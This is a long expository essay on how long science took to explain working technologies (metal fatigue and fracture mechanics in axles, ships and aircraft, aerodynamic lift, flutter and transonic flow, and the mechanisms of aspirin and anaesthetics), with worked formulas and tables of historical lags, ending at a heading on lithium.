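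*Fracture mechanics of micro samples* (2020) gives this as the reason engineers did not use Griffith's idea until 1948, when George Irwin and Egon Orowan separately added the energy of plastic flow to his account. Schütz shows that long delays were normal in this field. Wöhler allowed for the scatter in fatigue lives in 1860, but it was first named in 1927, and statisticians began to treat it properly only around 1945. Griffith's theory, however, was incomplete as well as neglected. There was little pressure to complete it until the wartime ship fractures, which also prompted the physicist Nevill Mott to develop one of the first theories of how fast cracks travel.

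Irwin, who worked for the US Navy, made the theory convenient in 1957. He showed that the stresses close to the tip of any crack that a load pulls open follow the same pattern, and that a single number, the stress intensity K, sets their size:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress far from the crack, a is half the length of a crack in the middle of a plate, and Y allows for the shape of the part. Y is 1 for a short crack in a wide plate. The crack runs when K reaches a critical value, the metal's fracture toughness. A laboratory can measure toughness by breaking a cracked sample. An engineer can then use the result for a wing or a rocket casing without calculating the energy of the metal's flow at the crack tip, provided the zone of flowing metal is small compared with the crack.

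The measured toughness still gives the energy that a growing crack absorbs. An aluminium alloy with a toughness (K) of 25 MPa√m and a Young's modulus (E) of 70 gigapascals absorbs K²/E, or about 8,900 joules, for each square metre of crack. Creating the bare surfaces takes perhaps two of those joules. Stronger metals, which are often less tough, soon made Irwin's method urgent. In 1958, several Polaris missiles burst in pressure tests and two steam-turbine rotors burst on trial runs, all because of crack-like flaws in the material.

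### From a crack's length to an inspection date

Suppose a plate of that alloy carries 150 MPa, and Y is 1. Setting K equal to the toughness and solving for a gives

a(critical) = (1/π) × (25/150)² = 0.0088 m

A central crack becomes critical when its half-length is about 8.8 mm, or 17.7 mm from tip to tip. Inspectors have to find it before it reaches that length, so they need to know how fast it grows.

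Paul Paris, an American engineer who had studied the failure of the Comet airliner at Boeing in 1955, supplied the answer in the early 1960s. His law is

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is how much the crack grows in each loading cycle. ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest stress intensity in the cycle, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each alloy. If m is 3, doubling ΔK makes the crack grow eight times as fast.

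In the example, let the stress rise from zero to 150 MPa and fall back once in every flight, with m equal to 3 and C equal to 10⁻¹⁰ (for K in MPa√m and growth in metres), which are plausible values for aircraft aluminium. At a half-length of 2 mm, each tip of the crack advances by 0.17 thousandths of a millimetre per flight. By the time the crack is critical, it advances nine times as fast. Adding up the growth from a starting half-length a₀ to the critical one gives

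N = 2/[C(σ√π)³] × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a(critical))

If 2 mm is the smallest half-length that inspectors can find reliably, N is about 12,500 flights. Inspecting every 6,000 flights then gives them two chances to find each crack. If they miss one crack in ten at each inspection, and the misses are independent, they miss one in a hundred both times.

N depends heavily on the smallest crack the instrument can find. A probe that can find a half-length of 1 mm raises N to about 22,300 flights, and one that misses anything under 4 mm lowers it to 5,500. Doubling the toughness of the metal makes the critical crack four times as long but raises N only to about 18,100, because the crack is short for most of the flights it takes to grow. Non-destructive inspection, which looks for flaws without harming the part, therefore matters as much as the theory. Ultrasound probes detect an echo from the crack, and eddy-current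 probes set up small electric currents in the metal that a crack diverts.

Sometimes no workable inspection interval exists. To save about 600 pounds, Boeing and the US Air Force chose a strong but less tough alloy for the lower wing of the KC-135 tanker. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) reports that the smallest cracks inspectors could detect there were nearly as long as the critical ones. In one case a crack reached critical length while still hidden under a fastener head. A fastener head can hide the same crack from every inspector, so their misses are hardly independent.

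### The Comet and the misleading test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air off Elba after 1,286 pressurised flights, and on 8 April another broke up off Naples after 903. The manufacturer had pressurised a test fuselage about 18,000 times without trouble.

Investigators recovered about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft's structure and reassembled it at Farnborough in England. The break had started near a window for a radio aerial, at a cut-out where the stress was high. They also repeatedly pressurised a retired Comet's fuselage with water until it failed at the corner of an escape hatch after 3,057 cycles.

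There are two explanations for the result of the first test. Schütz writes that the manufacturer had already used the test fuselage for a strength test, to avoid building a second one, and had pressurised it to twice its working level. That overload stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal compressed the corners, which hinders cracking. The aircraft that carried passengers did not have this protection. Tiffany and colleagues put more weight on manufacturing. Workers had drilled holes at the ends of small cracks in the Elba aircraft to stop them spreading, which was accepted practice, but in a metal of low toughness small defects make service lives vary widely. The two explanations are compatible, since defects could explain why three airliners had such different lives (903, 1,286 and 3,057 cycles), and the overload could explain why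 the test fuselage outlasted them all.

Airliner designers responded with fail-safe structures, which keep enough strength to fly after any one member breaks. They added straps and frames to stop a running crack, and proved the designs by cutting into real fuselages because fracture mechanics could not yet prove them by calculation. Between 1966 and 1977 the fail-safe wings of the KC-135 fleet suffered 28 sudden cracks, none of which brought down an aircraft. John W. Lincoln, an Air Force engineer, concluded from the loss of an F-4 fighter in 1973 that a second member protects an aircraft only if somebody finds the broken first one before the second breaks too.

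### The F-111 and the rule that cracks exist

The Air Force took a different course for combat aircraft, whose designers thought backup structural members were too heavy. After fatigue destroyed four B-47 bombers in about a month in 1958, the Air Force required each new type to survive a test four times as long as its intended life. The calculations assumed that the metal had no flaws at the start.

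On 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost its left wing while pulling up from a practice bombing run, and both crew members died. The aircraft had flown for 105 hours, while a test airframe of the same type eventually lasted 40,000. The steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had a forging lap, a fold that forms when metal is hammered or pressed into shape. AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of a design handbook, explains that a reinforcing rib was so close to the flaw that every inspection at the factory missed it. The crack had to grow only a short distance before it became critical.

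To return the fleet to service, the Air Force combined better inspection with a cold-proof test, which puts a chilled airframe under a heavy load. Cold makes the steel less tough, so a crack slightly too small to break a part in flight will break it during the test on the ground. Engineers can then use Irwin's formula to calculate the maximum length of any crack left in an airframe that passes, and Paris's law to calculate how long it can safely fly. The steamboat inspectors' cold-water test had worked on the same principle, but they could not calculate how many years a boiler that passed would remain safe.

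New rules turned this reasoning into a general requirement. A military standard adopted damage tolerance in September 1972, and a specification, MIL-A-83444, set out the details in July 1974. Damage tolerance means assuming that a part leaves the factory with a crack, and showing that inspectors will find the crack in time or that the structure can survive it. Manufacturers usually had to assume a crack of 0.05 inches (1.3 mm) at the worst place. They could assume a smaller one only after demonstrating, with 95 per cent confidence, that their inspectors found at least 90 per cent of cracks of that smaller size. The US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adopted damage tolerance for airliners in 1978, after fatigue had brought down an Avro 748 in 1976 and a Boeing 707 in 1977.

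Tiffany and colleagues judge that the military rules greatly reduced losses. However, Tiffany served on the committee that investigated the F-111 and is not a neutral witness. The Air Force also lost 37 aircraft to structural failure after 1972, and in the same report they attribute 44 per cent of those losses to fatigue. They complain that the civil rule's drafters accidentally left out the explicit requirement for fail-safe design.

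### What Aloha Airlines Flight 243 exposed

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was levelling off at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when the upper part of its forward fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out. The passengers were wearing seat belts, and the pilot landed the aircraft. It had made 89,680 flights, more than its design goal of 75,000.

The fuselage was fail-safe, with straps and frames to stop a long crack. But moisture had weakened the glue in a joint where two sheets of skin overlapped, so the rivets carried the whole load, and small cracks started at the sharp edges of many neighbouring rivet holes. Some of them joined into one long crack. A strap can stop such a crack only if the metal ahead is sound, and here it had many other cracks. In tests that Boeing reported in 1991, cracks of 0.02 to 0.04 inches in the holes ahead reduced a panel's strength by 20 to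 30 per cent. Each of these cracks is shorter than the single crack that the military rules assumed.

Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage, and specialists already knew about it in 1988. The Air Force had replaced parts of C-130 transport wings because of it in the late 1960s. When Boeing took apart a KC-135 wing that had flown 11,500 hours, its inspectors counted at least 698 tiny cracks. In the Aloha case, nobody had carried out the inspections that Boeing recommended, and American accident investigators criticised the FAA for not making them compulsory. The science had a gap, since its standard calculations followed one crack at a time, but much of the failure came from not using what specialists already knew. The FAA did not propose a rule on widespread fatigue damage until 2006, and had not made it final by August 2009.

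Confidence in inspection has also fallen since the 1970s. The early rules assumed that inspectors would reliably find every crack before it became critical, an assumption Tiffany and colleagues now reject. They worry about the limits of the instruments and about inspectors who grow complacent after examining the same part many times and finding nothing.

### Three clocks

This section measures the lags for railways from 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway began regular steam passenger services. For welded ships it counts from 1941, when the wartime programme made them common, although a few had sailed earlier. For airliners it counts from the Comet in 1952. The airliner lags are short partly because the Comet's investigators could draw on Wöhler's and Griffith's work, and Irwin's theory was already being developed. A forecast based only on the airliner figures would leave out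 most of the time the science took.

There is no established date by which inspectors could reliably detect cracks in axles or ships. Engineers now use fracture mechanics to time axle inspections, though Smith and Hillmansen note that a few axles still break. In 1990, the US Ship Structure Committee was still describing fractures that ranged from minor cracks to the complete failure of a hull. Neither fact shows how often inspectors miss a crack. Routine use of fracture mechanics is also incomplete for ships. Professional Mariner's *Hull crack in bulker suggests wider problem with brittle grade-A steel* reports that after a long crack nearly sank the bulk carrier *Lake Carling* in 2002, Canadian investigators found that no standard governed the fracture resistance of the grade-A steel in its hull.

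| Marker | Railway axles, from 1830 | Welded ships, from 1941 | Jet airliners, from 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 1860, Wöhler's fatigue tests (30 years) | 1958, brittle fracture of unwelded plate in the laboratory (17 years) | 1954, Comet fuselage in the water test (2 years) |
| Explanation | 1950s, fatigue as the start and growth of a crack (120 years or more) | 1946, notches and notch-sensitive steel (5 years) | 1954, fatigue at cut-outs (2 years) |
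| Prediction | 1870, Wöhler's allowable stresses (40 years) | Early 1950s, Charpy threshold, for wartime steels only (about 10 years) | Late 1960s, calculated crack growth and critical lengths (about 16 years) |
| Detection | Undated | Undated | 1974–78, inspection rules with a tested rate of misses, later judged too hopeful (22–26 years) |
| Routine use | By 1870, German rules on axle loads and shapes (at most 40 years) | No fracture standard for grade-A steel by 2002 (censored, more than 61 years) | 1978, FAA damage-tolerance rule (26 years) |

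## Flight: lift, flutter and high speed

Metal fatigue is only one way an aircraft can fail. Aerodynamicists also had to explain how a wing lifts, why wings and tails sometimes shake themselves to pieces, and what happens near the speed of sound. They solved these problems decades apart, so a single date for when aerodynamics caught up would mean little. The first good calculation of a wing's lift is slightly older than the first powered flight, so LeCun, and Simon and colleagues, are both only partly right to cite the aeroplane as a machine that came before its theory.

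The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903. Aeroplanes came into regular use around 1909, when the US Army bought one and Louis Blériot's flight across the English Channel persuaded European armies to invest. The lags for lift and flutter are therefore measured from 1909.

### How the Wrights corrected the data

The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, as NASA recounts. They had used the standard formula of the time,

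L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, had published tables of C. The coefficient k gives the force of the wind on a flat plate facing it. Its accepted value, 0.005 in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, came from John Smeaton, who also improved Newcomen's engine. By that figure, a 20 mph wind pushes on each square foot of plate with a force of two pounds.

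The brothers' flights suggested a value of about 0.0033 for k. A lower figure was already circulating. In an October 1901 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1901) discussed his friend's remark that experimenters had found 0.005 in natural wind but 0.003 in still air. However, correcting k reduced the predicted lift by only a third, and the glider had fallen short by two-thirds.

To find the rest of the error, the Wrights mounted a model wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel and rode it through the streets of Dayton, Ohio. The two forces should have balanced according to Lilienthal's table, but the wheel turned. This method was too crude for measurement, so they built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end and a balance inside to measure the force on a model. They tried up to 200 small wings and tested a few dozen thoroughly. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight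 Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. Besides using the wrong k, they had applied the tables to wings that were shorter, for their width, than Lilienthal's. They used the new measurements in their successful 1902 glider, but they still had no theory of why a wing lifts.

### Circulation and the boundary layer

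Air flowing over the top of a wing moves faster than the air underneath and reaches the back well before it. IMA's *How the Deverill Do They Do That* (2018), from a British mathematical institute, describes simulations and smoke-trail photographs that disprove a common explanation for this speed, which is that the air on top has further to travel over the curved surface and must meet the air from below at the back.

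Circulation theory starts by measuring the difference in speed. Imagine a closed loop around a section of wing. At each step along the loop, multiply the speed of the air in the direction of travel by the length of the step, and add up the results. In an undisturbed wind the total is zero, because the tailwind on one side cancels the headwind on the other. If the air moves faster above the wing than below it, something is left over. This remainder is the circulation, Γ, and the lift on each metre of span is

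L′ = ρVΓ

where ρ is the density of the air. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had the basic idea by 1896, but Starr, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, describes his account as obscure and purely qualitative. The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta used circulation in 1902 to make a good prediction of a wing's lift, and the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski published the general formula in 1906.

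The formula needs a value for Γ. Frictionless air could flow around a wing with any circulation, but with most values it would have to turn around the sharp rear edge at infinite speed. Engineers call the requirement that air leave this edge smoothly the Kutta condition, and only one value of Γ satisfies it. For a thin, flat aerofoil (a wing's cross-section) of width c, at an angle α to the wind, that value is Γ = πcV sin α.

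Engineers now define the lift coefficient as the lift divided by ½ρV² and by the wing's area. Substituting Kutta's value of Γ gives a coefficient of 2π sin α, which is about 0.55 at 5°. At that angle, a wing 1.5 metres wide in a 30 metre-per-second wind has a circulation of 12.3 square metres per second and a lift of about 450 newtons per metre of span, enough to hold up 46 kilograms. On average, the air above the wing moves about 8 metres per second faster than the air below.

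This calculation leaves out friction and the ends of the wing. Ludwig Prandtl, at Göttingen in Germany, accounted for both. In 1904 he proposed that friction matters mainly in a thin boundary layer. The air touching a surface sticks to it, and within a short distance, often a few millimetres, the air's speed rises to that of the surrounding stream. Outside the layer, the frictionless equations are accurate enough. When a wing starts to move, air from the boundary layer rolls up behind the rear edge into a vortex, which stays behind and leaves the wing with an equal circulation in the opposite direction. The boundary layer also explains why a wing stalls, or suddenly loses lift, when it meets the air too steeply. The slow air near the surface cannot keep moving against the rising pressure towards the back, and the flow breaks away from the wing.

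Prandtl published his theory of complete wings in 1918–19. Circulation cannot simply stop at a wingtip, so it trails behind in a pair of vortices that push the air around the wing downwards. The wing therefore meets the air at a smaller angle than it appears to. For the most efficient distribution of lift, the reduction in radians is C/(πA), where C is now the lift coefficient and A is the aspect ratio, the span divided by the average width. Combining this with the result for an aerofoil gives, for small angles,

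C = 2πα / (1 + 2/A)

At 5°, or 0.0873 radians, a wing of aspect ratio 6 has a lift coefficient of 0.548/1.333, or about 0.41, because the trailing vortices reduce its lift by a quarter. Prandtl's formula also explains part of the Wrights' difficulty. Their 1901 glider had an aspect ratio of about 3.3, against about 6.5 for Lilienthal's wing, and the lower ratio reduces the lift by nearly a fifth.

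### Why British experts held out until 1926

German specialists widely accepted circulation theory by the First World War, but British specialists did not until about 1926. These dates come from *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, a Max Planck Institute for the History of Science summary of research by historian and sociologist David Bloor. The British knew about the German work but found it unhelpful. They favoured a theory based on Lord Rayleigh's analysis of a tilted plate, in which the air separates at the front and rear edges and leaves a wake between. Rayleigh's formula gives a force coefficient of 2π sin α/(4 + π sin α), or about 0.13 at 5°. This is less than a third of Prandtl's figure for a wing, and Prandtl's figure is close to wind tunnel results. Rayleigh's analysis suits a stalled wing better than one in normal flight.

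Bloor traces the disagreement to how the two groups had learned to work. Mathematical physicists from Cambridge dominated British aerodynamics, while the Germans were mathematically trained engineers from technical colleges. The magazine Flying, in its account of Bloor's book, adds that the German colleges did not consider an interest in practical matters uncouth. Bloor concedes in his summary that explaining the disagreement by different cultures is close to a truism unless a historian can show what sustained those cultures.

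The British also had a scientific objection to the theory. It assumed a fluid without friction, and Starr notes that circulation cannot develop in such a fluid. The National Physical Laboratory near London concentrated instead on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction but were far too hard to solve for a wing before modern computers. Prandtl's boundary-layer theory answered the objection in principle. Researchers at Göttingen were willing to use a good approximation before it was fully justified, and they got usable wings sooner. Starr writes that during the war, designers outside Germany kept to thin, concave wings that were structurally and aerodynamically inefficient.

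New measurements and a persuasive advocate settled the matter. Hermann Glauert, an English aerodynamicist with a German father, studied Prandtl's theory after the war and promoted it in Britain. The theory could convert test results from one aspect ratio to another, which Rayleigh's could not. At the National Physical Laboratory, Bryant and Williams measured the speed of the air around a model wing and found that the circulation matched the lift. The physicist G. I. Taylor explained why the relation should hold in air with friction, if the loop along which circulation is measured crosses the wake at right angles. Their results and Glauert's textbook on wings and propellers appeared in 1926.

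### Flutter, from a bomber's tail to a formula

Lanchester also contributed to the study of flutter. In 1916 he investigated a Handley Page bomber whose tail twisted violently at certain speeds, by up to 15 degrees each way. He reported that pilots found it "terrifying". Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel*, a column by the aerodynamicist Barnaby Wainfan, explains the cause. Separate cables ran from the cockpit to the left and right elevators, the hinged surfaces that raise or lower the nose. When the fuselage twisted, the elevators lagged behind, one up and one down, and the air pushing on them twisted the tail further. The fuselage sprang back, the elevators lagged again, and the cycle repeated. Joining the elevators with a stiff tube stopped the flutter by forcing them to move together.

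Flutter can start in steady air because the structure's own motion produces the forces that keep it going. It usually needs two kinds of movement, such as bending and twisting, with the right delay between them to draw energy from the airstream. Buffet is shaking caused by rough air, such as the air a tail meets behind the wing.

In *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, Frazer (1929) traced the theory of wing oscillations to a paper that von Baumhauer and Koning presented in 1923. Frazer and W. J. Duncan had published a major study in 1928. Two historians of the field, quoted in Alembic Rare Books' *The Flutter of Aeroplane Wings*, credit Frazer and Duncan with using simplified wind-tunnel models to identify how flutter occurs and with giving designers cautious, detailed advice.

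Theodore Theodorsen, at the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), found a way to calculate the speed at which flutter begins. Theodorsen (1935), in *General theory of aerodynamic instability and mechanism of flutter*, built on the Kutta condition, so this part of the science had to wait for the theory of lift. He considered only the borderline case, in which an oscillation neither grows nor dies away. For a wing that bends and twists, the flutter speed is

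v = F × bωr/√κ

Here b is half the wing's width, ω is the natural frequency at which it twists, and r describes how far its mass lies from the twisting axis. κ compares the mass of the air around the wing with the mass of the wing, and F is a number the designer reads from a calculated curve. If the wing becomes twice as stiff in both bending and twisting, with the same mass, ω and the flutter speed both rise by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent.

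Theodorsen tested the method on small wings held by springs in a wind tunnel. For bending and twisting, theory and experiment agreed almost perfectly. For a wing with a moving aileron (the hinged flap that rolls an aircraft), the theory oddly predicted that flutter would stop above a certain speed. In the tunnel, a slight increase in speed near that limit took the wing from violent flutter to complete rest. Friction in the aileron's hinge made the results for a third combination less clear. Perry (2019), in *Theodorsen's and Garrick's Computational Aeroelasticity, Revisited*, recomputed the examples and judged the theory flawless, although the original hand calculations contained errors.

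A correct theory did not immediately help the average designer. *The Mechanical Aspect of Flutter* (1938) reported that knowledge still fell short of designers' everyday needs and that the amount of theory was bewildering. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Unsteady Aerodynamics, Aeroelasticity, & Flutter* cites a 1956 NACA survey that recorded 54 cases of flutter trouble in American military aircraft. By then, thin, swept wings for supersonic flight had made prediction harder again.

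### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The new suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State was extremely slender, with a main span 72 times its width. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, its deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute when a band on one of the main cables slipped. The deck then began to twist slowly, 12 times a minute, tilting up to 45 degrees each way. The bridge fell about an hour later.

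Three engineers, including Theodore von Kármán, a former student of Prandtl's, investigated the collapse for the US government. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reproduces their conclusions. The bridge could safely carry every steady load that designers usually considered, including wind. Nobody had realised that the aerodynamic forces that had wrecked smaller suspension bridges would affect one so large. The designer, Leon Moisseiff, said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse".

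Bridge engineers had overlooked what aircraft engineers knew, and had also forgotten lessons from their own field. Wind had destroyed several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, the last major one in 1889, and John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in wind. By the 1930s, leading designers attributed the old failures to traffic and poor workmanship, according to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, the engineering professor J. K. Finch reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and concluded that movements like that bridge's were not new, and that engineers had simply forgotten them.

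Physics textbooks long presented the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as resonance, in which gusts push a structure in time with its natural frequency. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, trace that account to a newspaper article published two days after the collapse. They agree with the engineers Billah and Scanlan, who argued in 1991 that the bridge's twisting reinforced itself and grew steadily with wind speed, as flutter does. The Washington State Department of Transportation also favours flutter as the explanation but notes that experts still disagree about details.

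Theodorsen's formula assumes that air flows smoothly around a thin wing. It would not have given the bridge's flutter speed, because air breaks away from a deck with solid girders eight feet deep. But bridge designers could have tested a flexible model in a wind tunnel before building, as aircraft engineers did. The US government now requires such tests for bridges built with federal money.

### Near the speed of sound

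Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. A shock wave then forms, drag rises and lift falls. This problem affected propeller tips by about 1920, but it did not regularly affect whole aircraft until fast fighters such as the Lockheed P-38, so the lag is counted here from 1941. Counting from the propellers would make it about 20 years longer.

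In steep dives the P-38 could exceed Mach 0.75, three-quarters of the speed of sound. Its nose then dropped further and the controls seemed to lock. Plane & Pilot's *Why Were P-38s Falling From The Sky?* dates the first known case to May 1941. Lockheed tried speed limits and extra control tabs, and the test pilot Ralph Virden died in a dive that November. According to HistoryNet, John Stack of NACA traced the problem to a loss of lift on the wing, which changed the angle at which air struck the tail and pushed the tail up. A small flap under the wing solved the problem.

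Stack could diagnose it quickly because he had headed a research division on high-speed flow since 1928. But his instruments failed close to Mach 1. ETHW's *Inception of the Experimental Research Airplane Program* explains that a tunnel could reach that speed when empty but not with a model inside, partly because shock waves bounced off the walls. Engineers collected the missing data with research aircraft such as the X-1, which broke the sound barrier in 1947. Around 1950 NACA largely fixed the problem by cutting slots in the tunnel walls.

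Richard Whitcomb used the improved tunnel to discover the area rule in 1952. Near Mach 1, the extra drag depends mainly on how the aircraft's total cross-section changes from nose to tail. Where the wing adds a square metre of cross-section, the designer should take about a square metre off the fuselage. In Whitcomb's tests, a narrowed body reduced the rise in drag by 60 per cent, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. The Convair F-102 fighter could not exceed the speed of sound in level flight until its makers applied the rule, a change that NASA estimates made it 25 per cent faster.

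### What engineers still simulate and test

Turbulence remains the main gap in predicting airflow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe it, but the eddies around an airliner range from metres to fractions of a millimetre, too widely for a computer to simulate in full. Engineers therefore approximate the smaller eddies, or all of them, with rules partly fitted to experiments. These approximations work well in cruising flight but are least reliable near a stall, where the flow separates from the wing. Simulations that calculate the large eddies directly do better there but need much more computing power. Aviation regulators still require manufacturers to demonstrate stalls in flight.

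### Why aerodynamics moved quickly

Kutta and Prandtl had a century and a half of mathematics about fluids to build on, whereas Wöhler had no theory of cracks. Wind tunnels let investigators change one feature of a model at a time without risking a pilot. Public laboratories in Germany, Britain and the United States paid for the tunnels with military needs in mind. Flutter and uncontrollable dives were also hard to ignore.

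Wind tunnels probably mattered most. Whitcomb found the area rule within about two years of getting a tunnel that worked near Mach 1. But Britain also had wind tunnels, a public laboratory and a war, and its experts did not accept the circulation theory of lift until 1926.

Wind tunnel tests can reveal a flaw in a design, but not a fault in an individual aircraft. Kitplanes describes V-tailed Bonanzas that fluttered well below their permitted speed because an overly thick repaint of the tail had moved the weight of the control surfaces backwards. A mechanic has to check the balance of each repainted surface to find that fault.

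| Marker | Lift, from 1909 | Flutter, from 1909 | High speed, from 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 1901, the Wrights' wind tunnel (8 years before regular use) | 1928, wind-tunnel models (19 years) | About 1950, tunnels that work near Mach 1 (about 9 years) |
| Explanation | By 1918 in Germany (at most 9 years); 1926 in Britain (17 years) | 1916 for one bomber's tail (7 years); 1928 for wings (19 years) | About 1942, Stack's diagnosis of the P-38 (about 1 year) |
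| Prediction | 1918–19, Prandtl's wing theory (about 10 years) | 1935, Theodorsen's flutter speeds (26 years) | 1952, area rule (11 years) |
| Detection | Not applicable, since the theory concerns designs | Undated | Not applicable, since the theory concerns designs |
| Routine use | Late 1920s, standard design method (about 20 years) | By the early 1950s, US civil rules (at most about 44 years) | Mid-1950s, new supersonic military aircraft (about 14 years) |

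## Drugs: effective treatments with unknown mechanisms

Chemists found most drugs by trial and error rather than by design. For most of the history of pharmacology, they gave new substances to animals, kept those that helped without obvious harm, and tried them on patients. Training a neural network is a similar search for whatever works. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* that at least half of all drugs date from a time when researchers watched how whole tissues responded and rarely worked with isolated proteins.

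A drug's target is the molecule, usually a protein, that it attaches to. Its mechanism is the whole chain of events from that attachment to the patient's relief. A drug can have a known target and a largely unknown mechanism.

### How aspirin works, and how pharmacologists found out

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Its chemist Felix Hoffmann had made the drug by attaching an acetyl group, a small cluster of atoms, to salicylic acid. Salicylic acid was already a best-selling remedy with unpleasant side effects, so *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* describes aspirin as probably the first "me-too" drug.

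Injured cells release a fatty acid, arachidonic acid, from their membranes. An enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, converts it into a compound from which other enzymes make prostaglandins, which cause fever and swelling and make nerves more sensitive to pain. In platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, this compound becomes thromboxane, which makes platelets stick together. Arachidonic acid reaches the working part of COX through a long, narrow tunnel. Aspirin enters the tunnel and transfers its acetyl group to an amino acid in the enzyme, serine 530, where it stays and blocks arachidonic acid from getting past.

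In 1971, the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops prostaglandins from forming, but not how it does so. He used a type of test in which blood or another fluid runs over a row of living tissues. Each substance in the fluid makes some tissues contract and others relax, and this pattern identifies it. *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology* (Aronson, 2020) describes one version with five tissues, including a rabbit's aorta and a strip of rat stomach.

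In the mid-1970s Philip Majerus and his collaborators made aspirin with radioactive hydrogen in the acetyl group, as *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts. A single protein picked up the radioactivity, at the same doses and the same speed as COX stopped working. In 1994 crystallographers mapped the enzyme's shape and found a tunnel in it. In *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995) mapped the enzyme after a close relative of aspirin had disabled it. The acetyl group was in the tunnel, and the enzyme had hardly changed shape, which ruled out the other obvious possibility, that aspirin disables the enzyme by distorting it.

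The radioactive experiments also allowed a useful prediction. Most cells can replace disabled COX, but platelets have no nucleus and cannot, so aspirin's effect on a platelet lasts as long as the platelet does. That is about ten days, which means that the body replaces about a tenth of its platelets each day. Suppose a small daily dose disables half of whatever working enzyme it meets. Just after a dose, the newest tenth of the platelets has half its enzyme left, the next tenth has a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The total still working is

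0.1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) ≈ 0.1

or about 10 per cent of normal. A dose too small to do much for a headache can therefore, if taken daily, shut down most of the platelets' thromboxane, and this is why doctors use low doses to prevent heart attacks.

People still disagree about when pharmacologists explained aspirin. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, when researchers mapped the disabled enzyme. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* lists at least five biological pathways that aspirin may affect, some of them identified in the 2000s, and concludes that its mechanism is still unclear. Here, a drug counts as explained once it has an accepted account whose main points have held up. Vane's account meets that test, because the discovery of a second form of COX in 1991 refined it without overturning it. The lag is therefore 72 years, compared with 96 if the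 explanation is dated to 1995.

### Anaesthetics, where a rule came before the explanation

In 1846 William Morton demonstrated in Boston that a patient who breathed ether could undergo surgery without pain, and surgeons soon used ether widely. Hans Horst Meyer in 1899 and Charles Ernest Overton in 1901 proposed the first theory of how it worked. They compared many anaesthetics and found that the ones that dissolve best in oil are the most potent. Since the membranes of nerve cells consist largely of fats, they supposed that an anaesthetic dissolves in the membrane and disrupts it.

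Their rule works surprisingly well. Anaesthetists measure potency by the pressure of gas at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For halothane this is about 0.0075 atmospheres, and halothane is 224 times as concentrated in olive oil as in the gas above it. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.68. If this product is the same for every anaesthetic, nitrous oxide, which is only 1.4 times as concentrated in the oil as in the gas, should need 1.68/1.4, or 1.2 atmospheres. That is about 15 per cent above the measured figure of about 1.04, even though nitrous oxide is 160 times less soluble in oil than halothane. The rule also correctly predicts that nitrous oxide alone, at normal pressure, is too weak for surgery.

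The explanation behind the rule held up less well. *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* points out that some anaesthetic molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, which dissolve equally well in oil but differ in potency. Other molecules resemble anaesthetics and dissolve well in fat but do not cause anaesthesia. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb tested anaesthetics on the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, in a fat-free preparation. The anaesthetics affected the enzyme, and those more soluble in oil were again more potent. The enzyme has no role in human consciousness, but the experiment removed the main argument that anaesthetics act on membranes. Many proteins have oily pockets, so an anaesthetic that acts on a protein would follow the same rule.

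Pharmacologists have identified several of the proteins that general anaesthetics act on. Garcia, Kolesky and Jenkins (2010), in *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*, consider the GABA-A receptor one of the most important. It is a channel that makes a nerve cell less likely to fire, and many anaesthetics strengthen its effect. Ketamine mainly blocks the NMDA receptor instead. According to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, it remains unclear which targets matter most in the operating theatre.

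Even a complete list of targets would not explain how changes in single cells make a person unconscious. *From molecule to oblivion* presents evidence for a dedicated brain circuit and opposes what it calls the "wet-blanket" hypothesis, the long-held assumption of most researchers that anaesthetics damp down the whole brain at once. Anaesthesia therefore passed the test for prediction after about 55 years but has still not passed the test for explanation after more than 170. Wöhler's safe stresses for axles also came before anyone understood fatigue, but engineers explained it about eighty years later.

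### Lithium and its surplus of explanations

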